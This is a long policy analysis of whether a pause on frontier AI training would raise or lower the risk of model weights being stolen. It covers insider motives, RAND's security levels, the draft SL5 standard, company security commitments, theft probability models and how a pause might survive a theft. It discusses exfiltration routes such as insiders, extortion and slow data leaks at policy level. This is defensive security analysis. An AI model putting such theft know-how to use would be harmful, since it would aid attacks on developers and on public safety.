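The best evidence on disaffected staff with access to closely guarded files comes from the CIA. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, one of the breaches that RAND cites to show that even organisations with strong security lose secrets. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte of leaking the tools. Schulte was a former CIA programmer who had fallen out with colleagues and managers. He leaked the tools without a buyer, and the threat of a long prison sentence did not stop him. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes.

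We can only infer how often a pause would produce someone like that. Researchers who have spent their careers on frontier models might resent an order to stop, and a few might decide that the models belong to everyone. Publication would suit them better than a sale, since it requires no contact with a foreign government. But anyone who published a model held back as dangerous would have to believe the danger was exaggerated. According to Axios, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe the reverse about their companies' strongest internal models. Opponents of a pause may also be quicker to resign, which would leave the weights with colleagues who support it.

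Some insiders might copy files because they suspect their employer of secretly breaking the pause. The MIRI draft includes whistleblower protection, which would give them a lawful way to report it. Training logs would usually be better proof of a violation than the weights.

### How many people still need access?

RAND considers it critical to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights. A pause makes this easier because, with no training run under way, nobody has to restart failed jobs or move intermediate versions between clusters.

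Cutting the number of employees who can copy the weights could reduce the risk of theft even if a pause gives those who keep access a much stronger motive to steal. Suppose 200 employees can copy the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so for a thief. The chance of at least one theft in three years is about 45%. If the company reduces the number to 20, the chance falls to 6%. If the pause also makes each of the 20 five times as likely to steal, the chance rises to 26%. Each would have to become ten times as likely to steal to cancel out the cut in access.

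Such a deep cut may not be practical. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, use inside the company, public services, and copies on other organisations' premises. A ban on large training runs removes only part of the first. Safety research would go on and might expand, and some of it requires looking inside the model. Much of the other work can be done through software that lets staff use the model but prevents them from copying the whole file.

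The people who kept access would also become easier to single out. A foreign intelligence service that learned their names could study 20 people for years, looking for debts to pay off or relatives to threaten. RAND lists extortion among the ways weights could be stolen, and extortion works on employees who have no wish to steal anything.

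## How well are the weights protected, and does a pause help the defence?

No AI company can yet expect to keep its weights from a leading intelligence service that makes stealing them a top priority. A long pause would give companies time to build that level of protection and make it cheaper, because large training runs would no longer spread the weights across thousands of chips. But the intelligence service would have just as long to find a way in, and the weights it wanted would not change in that time.

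### What the five security levels require

RAND matches its five security levels to the five classes of attacker described earlier. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security tests |
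| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Central storage, approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use the model without copying it |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, no personal devices near the servers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

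A thief needs only the least protected copy, so most other measures depend on first gathering the copies in a few monitored systems. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to those systems. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. Requiring a second person's approval partly makes up for wider access, because a thief then has to recruit or deceive two people.

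Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. A company can encrypt stored weights, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server could then read them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware that the server's own software cannot read. The hardware receives the decryption key only after proving that it is running approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step, though the technology was not yet ready for production. Two years later, the industry and government leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* still ranked it fourth among the most important tasks in AI security.

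Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft because the weights are so large. A one-terabyte file takes nearly 12 days to copy out at one megabyte a second, and 3.2 years at ten kilobytes a second. In a race with a nine-month lead, a thief leaking the file at the slower rate would have only about a quarter of it when the model went out of date. Under a ten-year binding pause, the same thief would get the whole file and the model would stay useful for nearly seven more years.

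A longer pause would require a tighter limit. For the theft to take longer than a ten-year pause and the nine months of catching up afterwards, the limit would have to be about three kilobytes a second. That is roughly the output of 15 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each, far too little for a company that runs thousands of them. A thief who could compress the weights would need less time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard that would barely hinder legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and harmful.

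The higher levels also require several independent layers of security, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If each layer stopped half the attacks that reached it, eight layers would let through one attack in 256. But this holds only if the layers fail independently, and a bribed administrator or a flaw in widely used hardware might let an attacker through several at once.

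RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the top levels. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

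### What the SL5 standard adds

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Their first draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, using methods years ahead of anything public.

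The draft describes one isolated network inside another. Researchers work on the outer network, which has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Each enclave must fit in one building and have a physical limit on outgoing data, which should prevent theft even if other defences fail. Staff would carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted drives.

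The buildings would follow many of the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They would have shielding against signals leaking from the equipment, interlocking double doors to stop anyone slipping in behind an employee, and no windows unless safety codes required them. At least two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times.

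Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Some of the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and chip makers do not design their protections to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining operations that are each permitted. Hardware fixes take years, so companies have to involve chip makers while new chips are still being designed. Private companies may also be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Experts are unsure whether encrypted links between distant buildings can withstand a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

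The target date may already be slipping a little. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart spoke of making SL5 an option within three years, ideally sooner, which would have been by mid-2028.

### What companies promise

Most of the industry's commitments are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier AI risks in 2025, and say that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

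Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends security of roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because less careful rivals might overtake a developer that stopped to meet them.

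Anthropic promises less for its current models. It aims to keep them highly protected against "most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights, and says it cannot guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, and any insider working under a state's influence, from the attackers its current security standard is meant to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. A binding pause would increase motivation most among the attackers these promises don't cover.

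Anthropic has also published dated security targets, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. By January 2027, it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI checking them for signs of theft or sabotage. By July 2027, it wants to have completed most of a long list of improvements that would together amount to a "major hardening" of its systems. It also thinks its models might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models most worth stealing could exist before the hardening is finished, and well before anyone expects to reach SL5.

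Anthropic's work on isolated networks shows how hard the last steps are. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of finished and revised plans, describes a prototype of what the company's everyday work would look like under extreme security. In May 2026, the company postponed the first phase from May to September to concentrate on ordinary hardening. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built test environments to measure how much productivity would fall, but had largely left out the accompanying physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

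Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model mainly to improve weight security and alignment, which shows that it considered its protection inadequate for that model. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than Anthropic had at the time. The new weights do not exist yet, so the company can improve their protection before training creates them. If training starts in January, Anthropic's own deadline for hardening will still be almost six months away.

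Since October, OpenAI has run its frontier training without internet access, KSL reported. This also makes it harder for a thief to copy weights out. The attack on Hugging Face in July suggests that the company's internal isolation was weaker than it had believed. OpenAI's chief security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft, but that does not commit any of the three companies to adopting it.

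### How much can outsiders check?

Outside reviewers have criticised the move from commitments to goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company now promises only to make a good argument for safety and judges that argument itself. The dated goals are at least easier to check than a general promise, and Anthropic keeps a public record of the ones it changes. But it judges its own progress and withholds details that could help an attacker.

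Reliable methods for outsiders to assess weight security are still being developed. The leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-level attack tests second in cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, though RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Until reliable methods are in use, a government checking whether weights were safe during a pause would have to rely heavily on what the companies told it.

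### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone breaking into a leading AI company and stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. The Meta and Mistral leaks did not involve a break-in at the developer. Anthropic's 2026 risk report disclosed an incident that the company contained within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

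This record is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because copying leaves the file in place and advanced intruders often stay hidden for years. A state that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and the victim might too if disclosure would alarm customers or reveal how it had discovered the theft.

If thefts by states usually stay secret, the absence of publicly known cases is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has already stolen one, and that the public would have heard about only one such theft in ten. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 47%. If the public would have heard about eight in ten, the estimate should fall to about 17%. Criminals are more likely than states to sell or publish what they take, so the absence of known thefts by criminals is more reassuring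 than the absence of known thefts by states.

With better reporting, a lack of reported thefts would be stronger evidence that none had happened. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law should treat the unauthorised removal of a powerful model's weights as a critical safety incident. But even a strict duty to report would cover only the thefts that companies notice.

An undetected theft before a pause would be a particular problem, because security built during the pause protects only weights that nobody has taken yet. The pause would also keep the thief's copy useful for longer, with no further effort from the thief.

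### What could defenders do with the time?

SL5 would disrupt a company's work much less during a pause than during a race. The requirement that each enclave fit in one building could prevent the company from training a model across several sites, but this matters little if it cannot lawfully train a large model anyway. The ban on interactive coding inside enclaves would slow researchers who change their software every day, but a company that only runs existing models can test and sign the software once and then leave it mostly alone. It would also have less new training data to check for hidden attacks, a problem that Thiergart and colleagues consider unsolved.

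The models that companies have not released would be the easiest to isolate. RAND did not think that any company could use standard methods to defend a system connected to the internet against a determined and capable state. A public service has to be connected, but a company could keep a single encrypted copy of an unreleased model offline and divide the key among several people. A thief would then need both the file and enough parts of the key. The company could not use the model for research while it was locked away, but that might be acceptable for a model considered too dangerous to release.

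A long pause would also give defenders time to replace equipment that they cannot easily fix. Chip makers could design better protection against physical attacks, and companies could build secure data centres from scratch instead of adapting existing ones. If the SL5 Task Force met its target, SL5 would be available for at least the last few months of a three-year binding pause starting in early 2027. A six-week pause would be long enough to change passwords, withdraw access and fix known flaws, but not to design new chips or build data centres.

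A pause can also free staff. Rojas reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects, including alignment. Engineers who know how the training systems work would be well placed to find their weaknesses, but they would need supervision because the same knowledge would help them steal the weights.

Governments could add money and information. The leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by sharing information about threats. They also wanted public investment in protections that no company could justify commercially. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national sprint to secure American AI systems at that level. A government that had agreed to a long pause would have a direct interest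 in paying for this, since the safety of the weights would affect its own security throughout the pause.

### What could attackers do with the same time?

A system that rarely changes is easier to defend, but also easier for attackers to study. When companies are racing, an intruder may lose access when the company moves to new servers or replaces the model. During a pause, attackers could build a replica of the system, practise on it, and wait years for a mistake. They could also place someone in a junior job and wait for that person to rise to a position with access. Freezing the software would also preserve any flaw that only attackers had found, unless the company kept looking for flaws and fixing them.

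Attackers would also have a stronger motive. In the earlier example of how an attacker chooses its effort, a three-year binding pause made the attacker try 2.4 times as hard. Defenders would have to cut the productivity of each unit of effort by a factor of 2.4 just to keep the rate of theft constant. If they halved that productivity every three years, this would take nearly four years.

A pause might also reduce the number of copies of the weights by less than it seems. A company that could no longer train new models would depend on selling the ones it had. Selling them to more customers means running them in more data centres, some owned by other companies, and each additional site is another place to attack. The company could keep its unreleased models away from these sites, but it would have to run the models it sells there.

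Revenue from customers pays for much of the security. In a one-sided pause, a company could lose customers to rivals with better models just as it was trying to build expensive new facilities. In a binding pause, companies would be safer from competition and could spend what they saved on training on security. Whether they did would depend on their owners and on any conditions governments attached to the pause.

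Governments could build the monitored facilities described in the MIRI draft to SL5 rules from the start, but those rules could complicate inspections. Foreign inspectors would need to see enough of the chips to verify the pause. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest internal clearance would need an escort who had it, and the company would log everything the escorted person did. These rules would limit what an inspector could steal, but also what an inspector could check without the host's cooperation.

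Companies might also relax their defences against attackers who still pose a threat. Anthropic says that security should be strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and that developers bound by such a regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. That is reasonable if the main worry is misuse and the regime controls how its members use stolen models. It would be a poor rule for a binding pause on training, because a government that secretly planned to break the pause would be a member of the regime and have one of the strongest motives to steal weights.

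### How the chance of theft adds up over the years

Even strong protection can fail if it has to work for long enough. A system at SL5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by leading states. Suppose this means that one such effort, kept up for two years, would fail 80 to 90% of the time. If the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one theft within T years is

P = 1 − s^(T/2)

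where s is the chance that the weights survive two years. Over a three-year pause, the chance of theft is 15 to 28%. Over ten years it is 41 to 67%. Protection that looks good over two years would therefore be little better than a coin toss over ten.

The result depends heavily on whether security improves faster than the attackers do. The table starts from the same level of risk each time.

| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of theft in three years | Chance of theft in ten years |
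|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 15–28% | 41–67% |
| Halves every three years | 11–21% | 19–35% |
| Doubles every three years | 20–38% | 87–99% |

If the risk kept halving every three years, the total chance of theft would never exceed 20 to 38%, however long the pause lasted. Whether the risk rises or falls matters less than the initial level of protection in a short pause, but more than anything else in the calculation if the pause lasts ten years.

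The starting figure may be too optimistic. Nobody has shown that a company can protect a file it uses every day from a leading state that reliably, and companies might adopt weaker versions of the most inconvenient SL5 measures. If a top-priority effort to steal the weights had a 50% chance of succeeding within two years, and the risk stayed constant, the chance of theft would be 65% within three years and 97% within ten.

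A constant risk may also be the wrong model. It fits an attacker who keeps looking for new openings, each with a small chance of success. But theft may instead depend on whether the system has a weakness that the attacker can find. If there is a 20% chance that it does, and finding the weakness takes less than two years, the chance of theft is 20% after two years and still 20% after ten. The truth is probably somewhere between the two models. A company could not easily tell from experience which was closer, because several years without a detected theft could mean that its defences had held or that it had missed the theft.

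The calculation also covers only one company. If three companies had comparable models and a state made a separate top-priority effort against each, the chance of at least one model being stolen within three years would be 38 to 63%, assuming the three outcomes were independent. A state that had to divide its best people among the three would have a lower chance. Protecting the weights at one company would achieve little if a thief could take an equally good model from another, so a binding pause would need a minimum level of security for every company with a frontier model.

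Most companies would also enter a pause without SL5, so preparing for it beforehand would protect the weights better than doing the same work during the pause. Suppose a top-priority effort to steal the weights has a 30% chance of success each year under existing protection (an invented figure). If companies took two years to reach SL5 and kept it for the third, the chance of theft over a three-year pause would be about 55%, with nearly all of the risk in the first two years. If they had prepared the buildings and chips in advance and could switch to SL5 within six months, as the SL5 Task Force hopes, the chance would be 27 to 37%. If SL5 were in place from the first day, it would be 15 to 28%.

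## What would one successful theft do to the pause?

A theft would put a copy of a frontier model outside its owner's control, probably for good, but it would not restart anyone's training. The harm to a pause would depend on who had the copy, whether the victim found out, and how dangerous the model was. A binding pause could probably survive a theft by one state if its members tightened their monitoring, but it would have much more trouble surviving the publication of a model that can help build weapons or automate AI research.

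| Case | Who gains | Can anyone undo the loss? | What the pause would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals the weights unnoticed | Its spies and any covert project | No, because nobody knows to try | Monitoring that assumes a theft has already happened |
| A state is caught | The thief, minus the cost of any penalties | Partly: penalties can offset the gain, but nobody can confirm deletion | Checks on the thief's inference, and penalties short of ending the pause |
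| Criminals sell copies | Buyers who cannot get the best models legally | Perhaps, if police find the few holders early | Customer checks by cloud companies, joint police work |
| Someone publishes the weights | Anyone with enough chips | No | Monitoring of small clusters everywhere, or defences against what the model can do |

### Why nobody can take a stolen model back

Barnett argues that governments lose much of their control once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because they then have to monitor inference and cannot confirm that every copy is gone. Even tamper-proof training records would leave doubt, since someone might have worked out the weights from signals the hardware gives off. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider.

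Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. A state that refuses inspections can later allow them. Recovering hidden chips would be difficult but possible with enough political will. Developing a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing one both fall into the worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse. Barnett treats covert theft much like public release, because either can put the weights on hardware that nobody monitors.

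Inspectors already need to watch the developer of a dangerous model, and a theft greatly increases the number of places they have to watch. By the estimates cited earlier, the world had about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and about 1% of AI computing power is outside large data centres. That 1% would make nearly 14,000 groups of 16 chips, each able to run a trillion-weight model. Inspectors would have to find the groups a state controlled if that state stole the weights, and nearly all the groups if the thief published them.

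The argument is weaker for models below Barnett's threshold, because a pause can still work when many copies of them exist. Even a dangerous model may become less dangerous as defences improve, though the copies remain.

### If nobody notices

An intelligence service that stole the weights undetected would probably use the model first for spying and codebreaking, and perhaps later for secret AI research. Other governments would still believe that only the developer had the model, and the victim would see no reason to ask for stricter inspections.

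*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause that helps to estimate how much closer a theft would bring the thief to overtaking the victim. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind have both stopped development. If the follower secretly resumed, it would need 12 months to match the leader, so the leader would have that long to find out and respond. This time shrinks as both countries add chips during the pause, to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Gan does not consider theft, but a follower that stole the leader's weights would match the leader at once. In Gan's model, no amount of monitoring could then deter a secret project if getting ahead were enough to win.

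The theft matters less if the thief needs a large lead, for example as much progress as the leader would make in a year at full speed. With Gan's illustrative inputs, the follower would need about 39 months to get that far without the theft and about 37 with it. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need about 14 months without the theft and about 12 with it. The theft saves only about two months either way, because the follower would still have to do most of the research, which requires chips. A country without a frontier laboratory would save far more time. For a close rival, the main benefit of an unnoticed theft would be using the stolen model itself.

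A pause could survive such a theft only if inspectors worked as if one had already happened. Barnett warns that someone may have copied the weights before the monitoring began, so inspectors would have to watch the developer and also search for places where a thief might be using the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including a group for detecting or preventing covert projects.

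If inspectors could not find such a project, the pause would depend on each government's own fear of the technology. A commenter on *AI 2040* described this problem in a case where the American and Chinese governments could both secretly run superintelligent AI. For the deal to last, each would have to refrain, knowing that the other might not. The commenter thought this possible but much harder than reaching the original agreement. Governments would need less restraint to forgo using a stolen model well short of superintelligence, but they would also fear it less.

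### If a state is caught

A victim that discovered the theft would have to convince other governments that it had happened without revealing how it knew. The accused state would probably deny it. The theft might not breach the agreement, because a pause that limited only training would not forbid a state from possessing or running someone else's model. Negotiators would have to add a ban on this.

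Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans among the usual means of enforcement, and disrupting dangerous projects as a further step. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that no country could remotely switch off another's chips, and concludes that states would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state caught stealing would already have damaged its reputation, so it would have less to lose by also starting a covert project. If the stolen model was not especially dangerous, the agreement's members could reduce the thief's advantage by giving one another access to the model.

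The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a treaty can survive the exposure of a very serious violation. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, but secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its scale. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

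No country left the convention in response, and the United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal. It had renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and a new arsenal would not have protected Americans from Soviet germs. A victim of AI theft might have more reason to resume development, because a better model could help it defend itself against the stolen one. The treaty's survival was a limited success, since the Soviet programme continued for about a decade after the first public accusation.

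*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains the best-known fictional theft of weights, set during an AI race between the US and China. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy Agent-2, the best model of an invented American company. The Americans notice, and the president authorises cyberattacks on China's leading AI project, but these do little serious damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By March, the American company has developed the much stronger Agent-3. In a binding pause, the victim could not develop a stronger model, so it could regain its lead only by leaving or breaking the agreement.

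### Should the victim stay in the pause?

Suppose the victim fears that the thief will use the stolen model in a covert project. Let q be the chance that the project succeeds if the victim stays in the pause, and q′ the chance if the victim resumes development. D is the damage if the project succeeds, and R is the cost of a renewed race. Staying has an expected cost of q·D, and resuming has an expected cost of q′·D + R. Staying is therefore better if

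(q − q′)·D < R

All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Assumptions | (q − q′)·D | R | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.10, q′ = 0.04, D = 100, R = 5 | 6 | 5 | Resume |
| Better monitoring cuts q to 0.05 | 1 | 5 | Stay |
| Resuming only cuts the thief's chance to 0.07 | 3 | 5 | Stay |
| A successful project does half as much damage | 3 | 5 | Stay |
| A renewed race costs four times as much | 6 | 20 | Stay |

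In the first case, the victim should stay in the pause if monitoring can bring q below 9%. Both sides therefore have a reason to accept more inspections after a theft. Inspections protect the victim without a race, and a thief that wants the pause to continue can accept them to make staying safer for the victim.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project wins under its Plan A below 10%, close to the first row's value for q, and concludes that such a project would not be worth attempting. A reader objected that China would benefit from signing the deal and continuing in secret even if the project failed, because the deal would still slow the United States. A thief would keep that benefit if the victim stayed in the pause.

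R may be far larger than 5. Gan's scenario starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering. If the danger ends when the first country completes the risky stage of development, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race at full speed and 7% when they first take a two-year mutual pause with safety research. If the second country also completes that stage, the chance is 99% without the pause and 79% with it. On a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100, racing immediately instead of after the pause would therefore add an expected loss of between 20 and 73. With R that large, the victim should stay in the pause in all the cases above.

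But a victim that would always stay in the pause cannot deter theft by threatening to leave it. Under this scenario's catastrophe risks, Gan finds that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance, so the follower has no reason to believe its threat. After about six months of safety research, racing is safe enough to make the threat credible. By about ten months, the growing stock of chips has shortened the response time so much that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries would pay. With the milder risks in Gan's main example, the threat is credible from the start.

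R also changes over time. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, has criticised *Plan A* for adding "dry tinder", meaning chips that companies could quickly redirect to AI research if the rules broke down. A larger stock of these chips could make a renewed race more dangerous. Safety research during the pause would reduce that danger, but the same chips could also help a covert project, which would raise q.

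Rules for leaving a pause affect how quickly a victim can respond. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. In Gan's main example, a pause can hold through month 18.9 if the victim can restart immediately, but only through month 10.9 if restarting takes two months. By interpolation, it could hold only through about month 4 if restarting took four months. Finke chose the notice period to address a different danger, that a country outside the agreement might build up its computing power. An agreement could require four months' notice for ordinary withdrawals and allow a faster suspension after a proven theft.

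### Could the victim threaten sabotage instead?

Sabotage would let a victim punish a thief without resuming its own training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disrupt each other's projects, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Its example of an escalation ladder goes from espionage through covert and overt sabotage to attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that each side understand the ladder in advance, so that neither misreads a cyberattack and escalates needlessly. After a theft, the victim could threaten any data centre where the thief tried to train a successor to the stolen model.

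A main objection, made in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that better hardware and algorithms would probably make this kind of deterrence temporary. The paper also counts the risk of escalation as a substantial drawback, though it acknowledges that a race carries that risk too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, adds that security would have to keep weights from criminals and terrorists while still letting rival states see and sabotage each other's projects. If a thief protected its covert project at SL5, the victim might be unable to see or sabotage it.

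The same agenda questions whether leaders would carry out the threat, since destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation and most past sabotage took place in wartime. Barnett is more confident that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would also enforce the rules on others. But even a determined government could probably not destroy every copy of a stolen model or every hidden group of 16 chips. Destroying a large training cluster could delay a successor without stopping the thief from using the stolen model.

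### Would a theft between near-equals matter much?

D might be small if the thief already had a model almost as good. The political scientist James Fearon gives another reason to doubt that a rival's AI would be decisive, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even if its own army is losing. Fearon doubts that better AI could reliably remove this threat, because a first strike on hidden and mobile weapons would be extremely complex and impossible to test beforehand. A defender could also smuggle weapons into the attacker's country. If Fearon is right, stolen weights would not let one nuclear power conquer another, and the victim would have less reason to abandon the pause. In the first row of the table, staying in the pause becomes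 the better choice once D falls below about 83.

A theft might even calm the weaker side. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, who studies military strategy at RAND, argues that leaders who expect a rival to become overwhelmingly powerful may consider a preventive attack, whether or not they are right. But he thinks China might be content to let the United States lead while copying its work through espionage, in which case an attack would be counterproductive. A country that had just obtained its rival's best model would have less to fear from that model.

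Gan's results partly support this idea. When the leader expects to win 60% of the strategic benefits in a renewed race, the pause can hold only through month 2.9, because the follower gains too little from cooperating. When each side expects half, the pause can hold through month 18.9. A theft that made the two sides more equal could therefore give the weaker side more reason to stay in the pause.

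But parity also leaves each side less time to respond if the other cheats. Gan finds that a pause between two countries with the same capability and computing power can hold through month 12.4 if a decisive lead equals a year of full-speed progress. If six months' progress is enough, the pause cannot hold at all at the same monitoring cost. Parity would therefore help a pause only if small leads did not matter much, and leaders who believed that small leads did matter might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

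### If criminals sell copies

A criminal who sold the weights could keep a copy and sell it again, and so could each buyer. Buying the copies back would not help, because the seller could secretly keep one. If each holder has a 5% chance per year of leaking the model to the public, the chance of a public leak within three years is 14% with one holder and 79% with ten. Police would therefore have the best chance of containing the model before the first few sales.

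The theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) shows how a failed sale can end in publication. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction the tools but attracted little money. In April 2017, it published many of them for free, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The next month, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. Criminals also used the tool to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

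The NSA may have lost control of some tools earlier. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had begun using versions of them in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files.

Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw a month before EternalBlue became public, and the worst-hit computers were those without it. A stolen AI model would be harder to defend against, because it could be used to look for new flaws after companies had fixed the old ones. But almost any hacker could run EternalBlue on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs expensive chips. The rules of a pause could therefore make a stolen model harder to run by requiring checks on cloud customers and limiting second-hand chip sales.

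A criminal theft might bring the members of a pause closer together. Fearon worries less about one great power overtaking another than about individuals and small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. He thinks the United States and China could share an interest in preventing that, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects cooperation on AI and biology to be much harder, because both also have many valuable civilian uses.

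### If the weights are published

Publishing the weights would remove the advantage of any state that had already stolen them. The model's owner would lose revenue as other companies began to offer the same model. If the model was not catastrophically dangerous, the pause could continue, with more capable AI available to everyone. Some governments might find this fairer than an agreement that left the best models with a few companies.

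Inspectors would still have to consider what people could turn the model into. The MIRI draft allows 10²² FLOP of training without approval, so anyone could train a published model with a trillion weights on about 1.7 billion more tokens. That is enough to remove its safeguards or make it better at a narrow task.

Theft of a dangerous model would strain the pause much more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider complete security against superpowers implausible, and argue that public release could be worse than theft by a rival superpower. A superpower has territory and industry that others can threaten, and its own reasons to keep the model from terrorists. Once the weights were public, governments would have to deter everyone who could run them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that if models useful for AI research spread, more groups would be able to work at the frontier, which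 would make a coordinated pause harder.

Members of the pause would then have to police small clusters or build defences quickly. Some governments might want to resume training, hoping a stronger model would help with those defences. In the earlier calculation, resuming was attractive because it reduced one covert project's chance of success. After publication, thousands of users with different aims could have the model, and a new one would help only if it could protect people from what the published model could do.

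## Is the risk of theft a reason not to pause, or to pause sooner?

The risk of theft is a poor reason to keep racing, because a race also produces weights to steal, and each new set is more capable than the last. It is a better reason to pause before anyone trains a model whose theft would be a disaster. But it counts against one kind of pause, in which a company with badly protected weights stops training while a rival continues.

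### Theft in a pause and theft in a race

A pause limits how capable a stolen model can be but lengthens its useful life. In an earlier example, a thief made one attempt every nine months, each with a 20% chance of success, and could expect to gain 1.39v from a three-year binding pause and 0.63v from three years of racing. Every model in that example was equally valuable. If each new model were instead worth twice as much to the thief as the one before, the expected gain from racing would be 3.55v, about two and a half times the gain from the pause.

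Pausing and racing are equal if each new model is worth 44% more than the last. The table shows how this break-even point moves if the pause changes the thief's chances, with the chance in the race held at 20%.

| Chance of success per attempt in the pause | Thief's expected gain from the pause | The race is worse if each new model adds more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, because security improves | 0.79v | 12% |
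| 20%, as in the race | 1.39v | 44% |
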